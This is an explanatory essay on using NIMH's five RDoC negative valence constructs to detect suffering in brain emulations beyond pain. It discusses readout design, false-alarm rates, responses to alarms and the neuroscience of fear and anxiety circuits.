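# The NIMH negative valence constructs as a checklist for suffering in brain emulations

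## Brain emulation, the removal of pain and the five NIMH constructs

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the components of a particular brain and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. The usual plan is to scan an animal or human brain in enough detail to rebuild its network of neurons in software, and then run the result. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call this a mechanistic simulation and describe the state of the network it would copy in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and similar quantities. Models built from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain already exist, but a mouse has not yet been emulated. A close enough copy may include whatever makes suffering possible in the original brain, which raises the problem of how to run it without doing harm.

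The best-known answer concerns pain. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a paper on the ethics of emulation in 2014, and Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports his advice. He saw no easy way to prove whether software suffers, so he thought researchers should assume, to be safe, that an emulated animal might well be as sentient as the real one. In practice this could mean "virtual painkillers or leaving out pain systems from the simulations". His example of cruelty is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, an announcement of the same paper, gives the aim as a safeguard against "software suffering", which covers much more than pain. Removing the emulated mouse's pain pathways should stop the pinch from hurting. But the smell of a cat may still frighten the mouse, and an emulated pup may still call for its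 mother, because neither reaction starts with tissue damage.

Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or potential tissue damage. For example, nerve endings in the skin respond to a pinch or a burn by sending signals to the spinal cord and brain. Pain is the unpleasant experience that nociception normally leads to. Under general anaesthesia, a surgeon's cut still produces nociceptive signals, but the patient feels nothing. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, roughly how good or bad it is to be in it. Suffering is felt negative valence that is intense or lasting enough to matter to whoever is in that state. Pain is one form of suffering, and fear and grief are others. An emulation without nociception has therefore lost one source of suffering, but anyone responsible for it still needs some account of the others.

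The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) maintains a list that could serve as a first draft of that account. The list is part of the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework that divides mental functions into broad domains and then into narrower "constructs", whereas older systems sort patients by diagnosis. The negative valence systems domain covers responses to aversive situations and has five constructs: acute threat, potential threat, sustained threat, loss and frustrative nonreward. No published work seems to have applied this list to emulations, so the case for doing so has to start with the purpose NIMH created it for.

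### What RDoC is for and how its matrix works

NIMH launched RDoC in 2009 because of dissatisfaction with diagnosis by symptom count. NIMH's *About RDoC* points out that two people can receive the same diagnosis with few or no symptoms in common. Many patients also meet the criteria for several disorders at once. Both facts make it hard to find a mechanism behind a diagnosis. RDoC therefore starts from normal functions, such as attention or the response to threat, and treats mental illness as a departure from them. It is a tool for organising research, not for diagnosing patients, and NIMH does not intend it to replace the diagnostic manuals.

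The framework centres on a table, the RDoC matrix, whose rows are the constructs, grouped by domain. Most of its columns are kinds of observation, which NIMH calls units of analysis: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology (heart rate, for instance), behaviour and self-report. The last column lists paradigms, the experimental set-ups researchers use to study each construct. Each cell gives examples that studies have linked to the construct at that level. The behaviour cell for acute threat, for instance, includes freezing. In NIMH's *RDoC Matrix*, acute threat has entries in seven columns, while frustrative nonreward has entries in only five.

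This format suits emulations better than a list of emotion words would, because of how its constructs are defined. NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that each construct is defined jointly by data about behaviour or cognition and data about the neural system that implements the function. An emulation has modelled neurons and, if it controls a simulated body, behaviour as well, so at least two of the columns have a counterpart in it.

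The format also works reasonably well across species. RDoC formally concerns research on people, but NIMH funds animal work that feeds into it, and Morris, Sanislow and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, point to a battery of behavioural tests in mice that follows the positive and negative valence domains. They add that much of this kind of work suits "biophysically realistic neural-network models", which are closely related to emulations. They also quote a critic's warning about what is lost by relying on circuits that many species share: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless." The self-report column is empty for a mouse emulation but would not be for a human one, and the circuits shared with mice would then cover only part of what could go wrong.

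### From three draft constructs to five

NIMH drafted the negative valence constructs at a workshop in Rockville, Maryland, on 13–15 March 2011, the second of six meetings. The proceedings, NIMH's *Negative Valence Systems*, make clear that the material was unsettled. NIMH staff brought draft constructs for fear, aggression and distress. The 39 participants split into one group for fear and aggression and another for distress. Both groups were free to revise the drafts, and only fear remained largely unchanged.

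While defining fear, the first group found a lower-level, anxiety-like response that seemed to involve different brain systems. The members agreed that it should have its own row but not on what to call it. It was eventually named "potential harm", and later "potential threat". The group decided that aggression is a behaviour that various motives can produce, so they split it up instead of keeping it as a construct. Defensive aggression could go under acute threat. They left offensive aggression, such as competition over resources, to the later workshop on social processes, and kept the aggression that follows a withheld reward as frustrative nonreward.

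Both subgroups of the distress group found "distress" too vague to define, and each independently proposed reorganising the whole domain as responses to kinds of adversity. That would have included fear, which the other group was already defining, so the members turned to the effects of prolonged adversity instead. This discussion produced the construct of sustained threat, though the participants were unsure whether it was a separate function or just acute and potential threat going on for a long time. They included it provisionally because of changes in specific brain areas, and asked for further clarification. Loss has a firmer origin, since sadness was the construct that researchers had nominated most often in a survey before the meeting. The group treated sadness as the response to a loss.

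The distress group also discussed blocked goals. Some members wanted this construct to include both failing to obtain a reward and failing to avoid something bad, but the final name, "frustrative nonreward", and its definition mention only reward. This matters for an emulation because an animal that repeatedly tries and fails to escape must be classified elsewhere on the list, probably under sustained threat (where the 2011 matrix has an entry for helplessness) or under loss, which includes the loss of control.

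The participants wanted a few constructs with well-characterised circuits, not a complete list. They left out some obvious candidates, such as guilt and shame, which fitted the measurement criteria less well. The list is therefore a selection of states that neuroscientists in 2011 thought they could locate and measure, and a state's absence from it is no evidence that the state is harmless.

### The five definitions

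NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* currently defines acute threat, or fear, as the activation of the brain's defensive motivational system, which promotes behaviour that protects the organism from perceived danger. The triggering stimulus may be innate or learned, and may come from outside or inside the body. One example is a mouse that freezes when a shadow passes overhead. Because the danger only has to be perceived, not real, a simulated hawk over a simulated mouse could meet the definition as well as a live one does.

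Potential threat, or anxiety, concerns possible harm that is distant, ambiguous or unlikely. An animal typically responds with vigilance, gathering information about the risk. A mouse in a brightly lit open space, for example, keeps to the walls and stops to sniff even when no predator is there. Triggers vary by species, and the 2011 matrix lists light for rodents and darkness for humans. NIMH treats anxiety as different in kind from fear, so someone who monitored an emulation only for freezing and flight could miss it.

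Sustained threat is an aversive emotional state caused by weeks to months of actual or anticipated exposure to conditions that it would be adaptive to escape or avoid. An example is the state of a hen at the bottom of the pecking order whose flockmates chase her from the feeder every day for two months. The definition also requires that the resulting changes in mood, thinking, physiology and behaviour persist in the absence of the threat, so the hen would still show them for some time after moving to a quiet pen.

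These three constructs differ in the nearness and duration of the threat. In acute threat, the harm is present or, in the workshop's terms, moments away and very probable. In potential threat, it may never arrive, and in sustained threat, it has gone on or loomed for weeks. The other two constructs need no threat, because the absence of something triggers them.

Loss is the state of being deprived of a motivationally significant object, situation or member of the animal's own species. It can be social or non-social, and NIMH's examples include shelter, status, control over one's own behaviour, loved ones and relationships. The response may be episodic, as in grief, or sustained. A puppy that whines through its first nights away from its mother shows social loss. Frustrative nonreward covers reactions to the withdrawal or prevention of a reward, when repeated or sustained efforts fail to obtain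 it. A dog that has always got scraps by begging at the table will bark and paw harder when the family stops giving them. Effort over time is part of the definition. NIMH calls a single outcome that is worse than expected a negative reward prediction error and files it under the positive valence domain.

An empty virtual environment may therefore still be distressing for an emulated animal. A laboratory might remove every predator, loud noise and painful stimulus, and with them the triggers of the three threat constructs. But if it also leaves out companions, shelter and food that the animal's brain has learned to expect, it supplies the triggers of the other two constructs, loss and frustrative nonreward.

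The five definitions describe different sorts of thing. Acute and potential threat are activations of brain systems, sustained threat is an emotional state, and frustrative nonreward is a set of reactions. Loss is stranger, because a "state of deprivation" is close to a description of the animal's circumstances, and the response to it is separate. A checker who confirms that an emulated pup has no mother has established the deprivation, but would still have to examine the emulation's activity to find out whether it responds.

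### Where pain stands in relation to the list

Pain is not one of the five constructs, and none of the matrix's six domains has a row for it. The closest match is probably a subdivision of perception, in the cognitive domain, that groups smell with bodily sensation. The 2011 negative valence table includes pain only indirectly, by listing "analgesia" among the behaviours of acute threat. A frightened animal can become less sensitive to pain. Its fear system is then active while its pain decreases, which is a problem for using the absence of pain as a sign that all is well.

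For an emulation, the list therefore complements a pain safeguard but cannot replace it, since an emulation could show no sign of any of the five constructs and still be in pain. Pain and the constructs do overlap, because a painful stimulus is also a threat. Laboratories often teach an animal to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. Removing nociception would remove that trigger and perhaps others like it, but not obviously the system that the trigger acts on. How much of each construct would remain has to be worked out case by case.

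### Revisions up to 2026, and the limits of a borrowed tool

The list of five constructs has barely changed since 2011. *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis* (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013) prints the October 2012 version, which has the same five under their present names. An older NIMH page, *Development and Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs*, dates from when the matrix had five domains and has the same definitions under slightly longer titles. NIMH has revised other parts of the matrix. It updated the positive valence domain in 2018, and has added the sensorimotor domain and altered the genes column. In September 2026 NIMH's *Acute Threat ("Fear")* still had the workshop's definition word for word.

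Fifteen years without revision does little to confirm the five constructs, because Morris and colleagues, who include several of RDoC's leaders, admit that science moves too fast for them to keep evaluating and curating the matrix. They also say they have begun to de-emphasise the matrix and want researchers to treat its constructs as exemplars, a passage that *RDoC more than a decade later* singles out as a sign of maturity. *A data-driven latent variable approach* (2025), by outside researchers, reports that an arrangement that splits the cognitive domain and adds a general factor common to all tasks fits brain-imaging data better than the current one. The five constructs are best treated as well-documented examples of how a brain can respond badly to its situation, and they may not match the natural divisions between such responses.

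NIMH built RDoC for psychiatric research, not for judging the welfare of software. The framework doesn't specify when a construct becomes a harm or how to tell whether a system feels anything. Psychiatrists want to know when fear departs from its normal range, and the 2011 group deliberately limited its definition of fear to the normal, adaptive kind. For their purposes, a mouse that freezes under a hawk's shadow is functioning normally, but someone responsible for a thousand running copies of that mouse still has reason to take their fear into account.

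## How a construct becomes something measurable in an emulation

To take an emulated mouse's fear into account, we need a way to detect it. The RDoC matrix helps because its columns list the signs that researchers look for in people and animals. The counterpart of such a sign in an emulation is a readout, a quantity computed from the emulation's activity or behaviour and treated as evidence that a construct is active. Some columns yield better readouts in software than in a living brain, but others yield none unless the builders model more than neurons.

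### The units of analysis, one by one

The genes column is the least useful. The animal's genes influenced the wiring and receptor densities that the scan copies, but genes don't switch on or off in the emulation unless its builders also model the production of new proteins.

NIMH lists 17 molecules for acute threat. Glutamate and GABA carry most of the fast signalling between neurons, so any emulation has to represent their effects somehow. But cortisol, oxytocin and orexin act more slowly, and a simulated network can run without them. A builder who leaves out oxytocin can't monitor it, and may also alter the states it influences.

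Emulations are best suited to measuring cells and circuits. An experimenter with a living mouse records a small sample of its neurons, whereas software can save the activity of every simulated neuron at every time step. NIMH's *RDoC Unit of Analysis* accepts indirect measures of a circuit, such as brain scans or the size of a startle response, which an emulation makes unnecessary. But a complete recording doesn't show which activity is fear. The acute threat entry has 22 items under circuits, and most of these brain regions have other functions too. Participants in the 2011 NIMH workshop thought that only a few behaviours had well-defined circuits of their own, such as escape, which depends on the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain.

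Physiology covers established signs that may not measure a circuit directly, such as heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size. An emulation has these only if it has a simulated body. Without one, a monitor could read the commands that the brain sends to the heart, but the brain would lack the signals that a real heart sends back. NIMH's *RDoC Snapshot* (2016) also lists average cortisol and ACTH, the pituitary hormone that prompts cortisol release, as physiological measures of potential threat. A model made only of neurons has neither hormone. Even if an emulation included cortisol, it would be an ambiguous measure, since positive events also activate the stress-hormone system, as the workshop participants noted.

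Behaviour also requires a body and an environment. A mouse emulation without simulated muscles can't freeze, so its stillness can't be used as a measure, and facial expressions require a simulated face. The workshop participants also suggested looking at what an animal no longer does well under stress, for instance when it falls back on habits. Such tests are easier to apply to software because they need only a task and a way to respond.

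Only a human emulation could fill the self-report column, and even then there would be few ready-made questions. For acute threat, NIMH currently lists two instruments, a fear questionnaire and a simple rating of distress. The workshop group that covered sustained threat, loss and frustrative nonreward didn't look for self-report measures, because the existing questionnaires relied too heavily on psychiatric diagnoses.

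The paradigms column lists ways to trigger a construct rather than ways to measure it. The acute threat entry includes fear conditioning, the cold pressor test (a hand in ice water), breathing air rich in carbon dioxide, and the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people speak in front of unresponsive judges. Removing nociception would probably make the ice water and the shock usually used in fear conditioning ineffective. The carbon dioxide test would need simulated blood chemistry. A laboratory therefore has to find out which paradigms still work in its emulation before it can interpret a readout that shows no response.

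### Building a readout from the source animal

No one has yet validated a distress readout in an emulated mammal. The steps below adapt what neuroscientists already do with living brains.

The first step is to log the triggers for each construct. For threats, the log can list the times when a shadow passed or a cat's smell appeared. Loss and frustrative nonreward are harder to log because their triggers are absences, such as a feeder that stayed empty after the mouse had learned to expect food there. The log should also include neutral events of similar strength, because a readout trained only on threats and quiet periods may detect any sudden change.

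The second step is to train the readout on recordings from the source animal, meaning the animal, or at least the species, whose brain the emulation copies. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of neural activity,

$$y(t) = w_1 r_1(t) + w_2 r_2(t) + \dots + w_n r_n(t)$$

where $r_i(t)$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ at time $t$. The trainer chooses the weights $w_i$ so that $y$ is high during the state and low otherwise, and the monitor raises an alarm when $y$ passes a threshold.

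Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, built a readout of roughly this kind. They blew short puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both species blinked at once, then kept the eye partly closed for longer. A first group of four volunteers called the puffs unpleasant. Under ketamine, at a dose that left them awake, they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but the lingering closure shrank and they mostly stopped finding the puffs aversive. The researchers therefore treated the blink as a reflex and the lingering closure as emotional behaviour. Mice can't describe their state, but a series of puffs also made them lick less for a liquid food reward, which suggests something broader than an irritated eye.

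The team then recorded from inside the brains of mice and of people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. They used 10 mice, with three or four probes in each recording session, and recorded many thousands of mouse neurons in total. In both species, the signal from a puff spread across the brain within a fraction of a second, and slower activity then persisted in widely scattered places. Ketamine shortened the slower activity but left the fast spread intact.

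To get a single score for the mice, the researchers compared each neuron's firing a few seconds after a series of eight puffs with its firing just before the series. They gave more weight to neurons with a larger difference relative to their variability. They also subtracted the part of the weighting that reflected the immediate reaction to each puff, so that the score would not merely track eyelid movement. The score rose over the eight puffs and took tens of seconds to fall back.

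A simple model fits this pattern. Each puff pushes the score $x$ towards a ceiling, and between puffs it decays as

$$x(t) = x_0 e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $x_0$ is its value when the puff ends and $\tau$ sets how long the state lasts. Changing only $\tau$ was enough to reproduce the effect of ketamine. Some made-up values show why that matters. The mice had 2.75 seconds between the end of one puff and the start of the next. If $\tau$ is 10 seconds, 76% of the state remains when the next puff arrives, so the puffs add up. If $\tau$ is 1 second, only 6% remains and each puff starts almost from nothing. A monitor that checked only the height of each peak could miss this difference, so a readout should follow duration and build-up as well.

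One reason for caution about copying the method is how the patients were selected. Of 14 people with comparable ketamine infusions, the neural analysis used the 7 whose lingering closure fell under the drug and recovered afterwards. That's a sensible way to look for the neural side of the effect, but it leaves open how often a similar readout would work in people who weren't selected this way.

The other reason is that the weights belong to particular neurons, and a neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another. If the scan destroys the brain, researchers have to record from the animal beforehand and then find the same neurons in the scan. They could instead attach weights to regions and cell types, which works across animals but loses much of the detail that made an emulation attractive to monitor.

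### Testing it

The third step is to test the readout on triggers of the same construct that were not used in training, because a readout that responds only to air puffs detects air puffs, not the construct. *Distributed circuits underlying anxiety* describes a promising case in mice. Slow rhythms (4–12 cycles per second) in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex become more synchronised when a mouse explores either a raised maze or an open arena than when it is somewhere familiar, so one measure covers two triggers. Novelty could also explain the difference, because the comparison is with a familiar place. A stricter test would add a place that is new but safe.

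Human brain imaging has gone further with this kind of testing. *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (Chang, Gianaros and colleagues, 2015) uses brain scans of 121 people to derive a pattern of activity that predicts how bad unpleasant pictures make people feel, and tests it on 61 others. The pattern distinguished strong negative emotion from weak with 93.5% accuracy, and emotion from physical pain with 92%. It did not respond to pain, which suggests that a pain monitor could miss this sort of distress.

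A later experiment, with one researcher in common, tested whether a single pattern could cover several kinds of unpleasantness. Fifty-five volunteers in a scanner received 96 stimuli at four strengths, consisting of painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. After each stimulus, they rated how much they wanted to avoid it in future. The researchers fitted five patterns together: one for what the four kinds had in common, and one for each kind. In people whose data they had left out of the fitting, the common pattern's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.66 for heat, 0.49 for pictures, 0.43 for pressure and 0.31 for sounds. The specific patterns' predictions correlated at between 0.25 and 0.64 for their own kind of stimulus and mostly failed for the rest. Each type of pattern explained some of the variation in ratings that the other could not, usually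 between a fifth and a third of the total. A monitor would therefore lose information if it used only a single distress score or only separate detectors for each kind.

In 49 of 55 checks, most of them on a further 401 participants, these patterns responded when they should have, and only then. One of the failures matters a lot for emulations. Neither the common pattern nor the sound pattern tracked how unpleasant listeners found recordings of people crying or of gunshots, which are unpleasant because of what they mean. Many of the triggers that remain when pain is removed are also unpleasant because of their meaning. An empty nest, for example, distresses an animal only because of what the animal expected to find there.

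The fourth step is to check that the readout separates distress from arousal and from reward. A mouse is highly aroused both when it flees and when it mates, so the right controls are pleasant events of similar intensity. In one follow-up sample of 95 people, the common pattern responded clearly to unpleasant pictures (an effect of 0.86 standard deviations) and hardly at all to pleasant ones (0.07). Pictures are weak rewards, however, so an emulated mouse would need tests with food or the return of a companion. Kauvar and colleagues used a neutral tone as a control in their mice. The tone also left some persistent activity, though for less time than a puff, and ketamine shortened this activity too, so lingering activity by itself does not indicate distress.

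The fifth step is to simulate a drug that relieves the state in the source animal, which should lower the readout. Ketamine, for example, blocks NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, so a simulated dose would reduce the current through them. This is possible only if the emulation models those receptors separately. The dose must also leave other functions intact, since a deep enough anaesthetic would suppress any readout. When Kauvar and colleagues added the sedative xylazine to ketamine, the mice lost both the blink and the lingering eye closure, so the combination's effect was not specific to emotion.

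In their other drug tests, diazepam, which relieves anxiety, and buprenorphine, an opioid painkiller, did not separate the lingering closure from the blink as ketamine did. A readout calibrated on ketamine may therefore be a poor anxiety monitor. It may measure dissociation, the sense of detachment that the drug produces, more than relief.

A drug that causes the state allows the reverse check. *The Oscillatory Profile Induced by the Anxiogenic Drug FG-7142* reports that an anxiety-inducing drug changed the rhythms linking the prefrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus in rats, and that electrical stimulation of one prefrontal area reversed the change. But the rats were anaesthetised and presumably felt little or nothing, so a readout could pass this check without showing felt distress.

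The sixth step tests causation by silencing and activating the circuit. Both are easy in software. Activation may produce the state the monitor is meant to prevent, so it makes sense to silence first and rely on existing animal data for activation where possible. Silencing also has to be precise. According to *Neuroinflammation mechanisms of neuromodulation therapies for anxiety and depression*, connections from the basolateral amygdala to the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus promote anxiety, while those to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (a nearby region) reduce it. Silencing the whole basolateral amygdala might therefore have little net effect, and a tester could wrongly conclude that it has no role.

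The conclusion also depends on exactly what the tester silences. When Kauvar and colleagues silenced the part of the mouse thalamus that relays touch from the eye to the cortex, the lingering closure decreased relative to the blink. This shows that the lingering closure depends on the forebrain, but not that the persistent activity causes it, because silencing the relay also cuts off the touch input.

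In the experiment with four kinds of stimulus, the common pattern drew partly on regions usually associated with pain, from the brainstem through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex. If the builders of an emulation without pain have removed or silenced some of these regions, a readout trained on intact animals loses part of its input, and its value may be too low whatever state the emulation is in. The builders would have to retrain the readout, ideally on animals with the same pathways blocked.

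### Why most alarms could be false

Even a readout that passes all these tests can give mostly false alarms when distress is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 time windows and the emulation is distressed in 100 of them (1%). If the readout has a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 90 of those 100 windows. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are then correct.

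If each window lasts a second, the 10,000 windows take less than three hours and an alarm sounds every 17 seconds on average. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. The 93.5% accuracy that Chang and colleagues achieved would not solve the problem. If sensitivity and specificity were both 93.5%, about 13% of alarms would be correct. Even that estimate is generous, because they were comparing strong emotion with weak emotion, not searching through hours of calm.

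A second readout helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. The table assumes that both readouts have the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Distressed windows missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One readout | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| Both readouts agree, errors independent | 81 | 25 | 19 | 77% |
| Either readout, errors independent | 99 | 965 | 1 | 9% |
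| Both agree, but half of the first readout's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second | 81 | 260 | 19 | 24% |

Requiring agreement makes alarms about five times as reliable but misses nearly twice as many distressed windows. The last row is probably more realistic, because a bout of running can raise both a neural score and a simulated heart rate. Two readouts from the same recordings are likely to share even more of their errors. A better pairing might be a neural score and a choice test, such as whether the emulated mouse later avoids the place where the alarm went off.

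The trigger log also helps, because it changes the prior probability of distress in a given window. If distress is present in 20% of the windows that follow a known trigger, 82% of the same single readout's alarms in those windows are correct. Duration can help too, because a state that decays over tens of seconds should set off alarms in many windows in a row, unlike random noise. However, waiting for a run of alarms delays the response, and relying on the log makes it easier to dismiss distress with a cause nobody thought of.

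### What to do when an alarm sounds

The simplest response is to pause the emulation, which gives staff time to examine the data. Pausing doesn't reduce fidelity if the software saves the complete state and the simulated world stops too, and it disrupts so little that it's practical even when most alarms are false. But the emulation resumes in the same state, so staff still have to decide what to do about the problem.

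Staff could instead return to an earlier snapshot, a saved state from which they can restart or copy the emulation. This removes the aftermath of the episode, including any fear memory, along with everything else the emulation has learned since the snapshot. It doesn't undo the distress that has already occurred, and whether erasing the memory makes that distress matter less is an ethical question that staff can't settle with any readout. If the software is deterministic and nobody changes the inputs, the rerun will produce the same distress. For sustained threat, the last snapshot from before the distress might be weeks old. Repeatedly restoring snapshots would also bias the results, because staff would keep only the calm runs.

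Staff could change the environment without altering the modelled brain, for example by dimming the light, refilling the feeder or bringing back a companion. The experiment would then no longer have the conditions that the researchers planned. This response works only if staff find the right trigger, and relief comes only as fast as the brain's own dynamics allow. Relief could take less than a minute after a series of air puffs, but the effects of sustained threat, by definition, outlast the threat.

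The most invasive option is to damp the circuit, by scaling down its activity or simulating a drug. This can work when nobody knows the trigger, and it may be the quickest way to stop a severe state. It also reduces fidelity the most, because the emulation no longer behaves as the source animal would. Ketamine's effect on responses to a neutral tone suggests that damping could disturb much more than distress, and the amygdala's opposing connections suggest that damping a whole region could even make anxiety worse. If the monitor takes its input from the damped neurons, damping will stop the alarm whether or not it stops the distress, so staff would need a readout from elsewhere in the brain, or from behaviour, to know whether the treatment had worked.

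## Acute and potential threat: fear and anxiety

NIMH classifies a mouse's response to a cat ten paces away under acute threat, and its response to entering a field where cats sometimes hunt under potential threat, because the harm there is more distant and less certain. The cat hasn't touched the mouse in either case, so fear and anxiety are the easiest constructs to check against the removal of nociception. Neuroscientists have already run many of the relevant experiments on living animals.

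### Stages of imminence

The idea of sorting defences by the nearness of a threat owes much to Michael Fanselow, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part in the 2011 workshop. In his theory of predatory imminence, which dates from the 1980s, nearness is psychological and combines distance, time and probability. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares Fanselow's stages with the NIMH constructs, and the table below follows that comparison.

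| Stage | What brings it on | What a rodent does | NIMH construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred activity | No danger in prospect | Feeds, mates, explores | None |
| Pre-encounter | Leaving safety for a place where danger has occurred before | Eats fewer but larger meals, approaches things with its body stretched out, retreats to the nest | Potential threat |
| Post-encounter | Detecting a predator, or a signal that harm is imminent | Freezes, often in a corner or against a wall | Acute threat |
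| Circa-strike | A predator touching the animal or about to | Screams, jumps, struggles, runs erratically | None |

Fanselow and others tested the early stages with rats that lived for long periods in an enclosure with a safe nest and a feeding area, where they pressed a lever for food. The researchers made feeding risky by giving shocks at random through the floor. When shocks were rare, the rats left the nest less often but ate more each time, so they kept their weight. When shocks became more frequent, the rats ate less overall and lost weight. The shock rate that suppressed feeding was about the same as the rate that makes rats freeze.

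The same stimulus therefore produced anxiety when it was unlikely and fear when it was likely. For an emulation, the trigger log has to record what the event was, how often it happens, and how well the animal can predict it. The pattern also appears in people. Smith and colleagues cite a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who felt more threatened by the virus shopped less often and bought more per trip.

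NIMH has no construct for the circa-strike stage, which resembles panic, and Smith and colleagues recommend adding one. The omission matters for emulations because panic can occur without a predator. Breathing carbon dioxide makes rodents struggle and jump, and it causes panic-like reactions in people, especially those with panic disorder. The periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that organises escape, mediates both this reaction and the response to a predator's grip. A checklist for emulations could include panic under acute threat, which is defined broadly enough to cover it, but should have a separate measure for it.

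### From a shadow or a smell to flight

In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister introduced the looming test, which frightens a mouse with a simple image. A screen above the enclosure shows a dark disc expanding rapidly on a grey background, roughly as a diving hawk would look from below, and the mouse runs or freezes. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* describes the test as reliable in mice, zebrafish and locusts. The disc is already a crude computer graphic, so an emulated mouse with working eyes probably wouldn't need a more realistic stimulus.

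The signal travels from the retina to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, gives several reasons to think the colliculus drives the response: overhead shadows activate it, electrical or chemical stimulation of it produces defensive behaviour, and lesions impair defence. Mice can react within 250 milliseconds, which suggests that the signal passes through only a few steps before it reaches the brainstem. The route divides early, and *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* attributes running and freezing to separate midbrain circuits. Monitoring only one of these circuits could therefore miss the other behaviour.

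The smell of a predator is processed along a different route, which begins with the medial amygdala. This area seems mainly to encode what the smell is. The signal then passes to the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and from there to the periaqueductal grey, among other places, and the animal freezes or flees. The visual and olfactory routes both reach the periaqueductal grey, but they overlap much less before it.

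The circuits that NIMH lists for acute threat include the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, but not the superior colliculus. A fear monitor for an emulated mouse built from that list alone would therefore omit the first brain region to process a looming shadow.

### Switching on fear in the hypothalamus

The looming test shows that a painless stimulus can trigger fear. A stronger test is to trigger it with no external threat. In *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015) did this by making one type of neuron in the ventromedial hypothalamus of mice sensitive to blue light. They then switched the neurons on through an optical fibre while the mice sat in their home cages.

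The mice froze within half a second. After roughly eight seconds of freezing, about half of them burst into a run at more than 30 centimetres per second, often jumping vigorously. Running required about five times as much light as freezing. Mice also left the side of a box where they received light too weak to cause either response, and moderate light made them stop feeding, fighting or mating. The same neurons thus produced the behaviour of several imminence stages, depending on how strongly the researchers stimulated them.

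The state also persisted after the light went off. Mice that were frozen at that moment began moving around the edge of the cage faster than normal. This extra speed decayed with a time constant of about 26 seconds, so about a tenth of it would remain after a minute. The level of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood nearly doubled.

Kunwar and colleagues argue that one should expect these properties (intensity that scales, persistence, a negative direction and effects on many behaviours) of an emotional state rather than a reflex. They don't say that the mice felt fear. *The ecology of human fear* reports that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux wants researchers to speak of "threat-induced defensive reactions" instead of "fear", and to treat feelings separately. Kunwar and colleagues do cite reports that electrical stimulation of this part of the hypothalamus caused anxiety and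 panic attacks in people, and that stimulation of the upper periaqueductal grey made people feel afraid. Electrodes also activate passing nerve fibres, so these reports don't show that the same cell type was responsible.

The researchers then killed more than 90% of the light-sensitive cell type in other mice. These mice spent much more time close to a caged rat, and some hung on to the mesh and tried to poke their noses through. But they still ran or froze under a looming disc about as much as normal mice did. The hypothalamic neurons are therefore important for defence against a rat but apparently not needed for defence against a hawk, which fits the two separate routes. If a laboratory silenced only these neurons to make an emulated mouse fearless, the mouse could pass a test with a cat's smell and still be terrified by a shadow.

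### What the removal of nociception takes away

Removing nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, would stop shocks, burns and pinches from triggering fear. It would also silence a strong input to the ventromedial hypothalamus from a brainstem relay for noxious signals, and prevent some panic, because being bitten is part of what triggers it. Signals from looming shadows, predator odours and the sight of a rat would still reach the intact defensive circuits.

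Without nociception, a shock could no longer teach an animal to fear the tone that comes before it. But Kunwar and colleagues replaced the shock with direct stimulation of hypothalamic neurons. They let each mouse choose between two distinguishable chambers and used light to activate the neurons whenever it entered the one it preferred. After 20 minutes, the mice avoided that chamber even with the light off, and a day later they still showed about 38% of the change in preference. So learned fear requires an aversive signal in the brain, but that signal can be produced without tissue damage.

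It is unclear whether a natural but painless threat would produce a strong enough signal. The training used light that made mice freeze or run, whereas weaker light that only drove them out of a chamber left no lasting association. An emulated mouse might therefore learn to fear a place where a shadow sent it running for cover, but not a place where it caught a faint smell of fox.

An emulation could also inherit fears that the source animal learned before its brain was scanned. If memories lie in the connections between neurons, a faithful scan copies them, and deleting the nociceptors afterwards would not remove them. *Anxiety, fear, panic* reports that mice given ten unannounced shocks later behaved more anxiously in an arena with a gradient of light, froze more after a single new shock, and showed more panic-like responses to white noise at 75 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner.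 An emulation of one of these mice could start with all three changes, though without nociceptors it could never feel a shock.

An emulation that includes plasticity can lose old fears and acquire new ones. An animal that repeatedly hears the tone without the shock usually stops fearing it, a process called extinction, which depends on new learning. An emulation with fixed connections can't acquire new fears, but a tone that frightened the source animal might frighten it as much on the thousandth hearing as on the first.

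Some builders might prefer to remove pain more thoroughly by deleting brain regions that process it. The periaqueductal grey would be a likely candidate because it regulates pain. Deleting it would probably also abolish freezing and flight, while leaving the amygdala and much of the rest of the threat circuitry running. The emulation would then look calm from its behaviour, but it would be very hard to tell whether it was.

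### Anxiety without a visible threat

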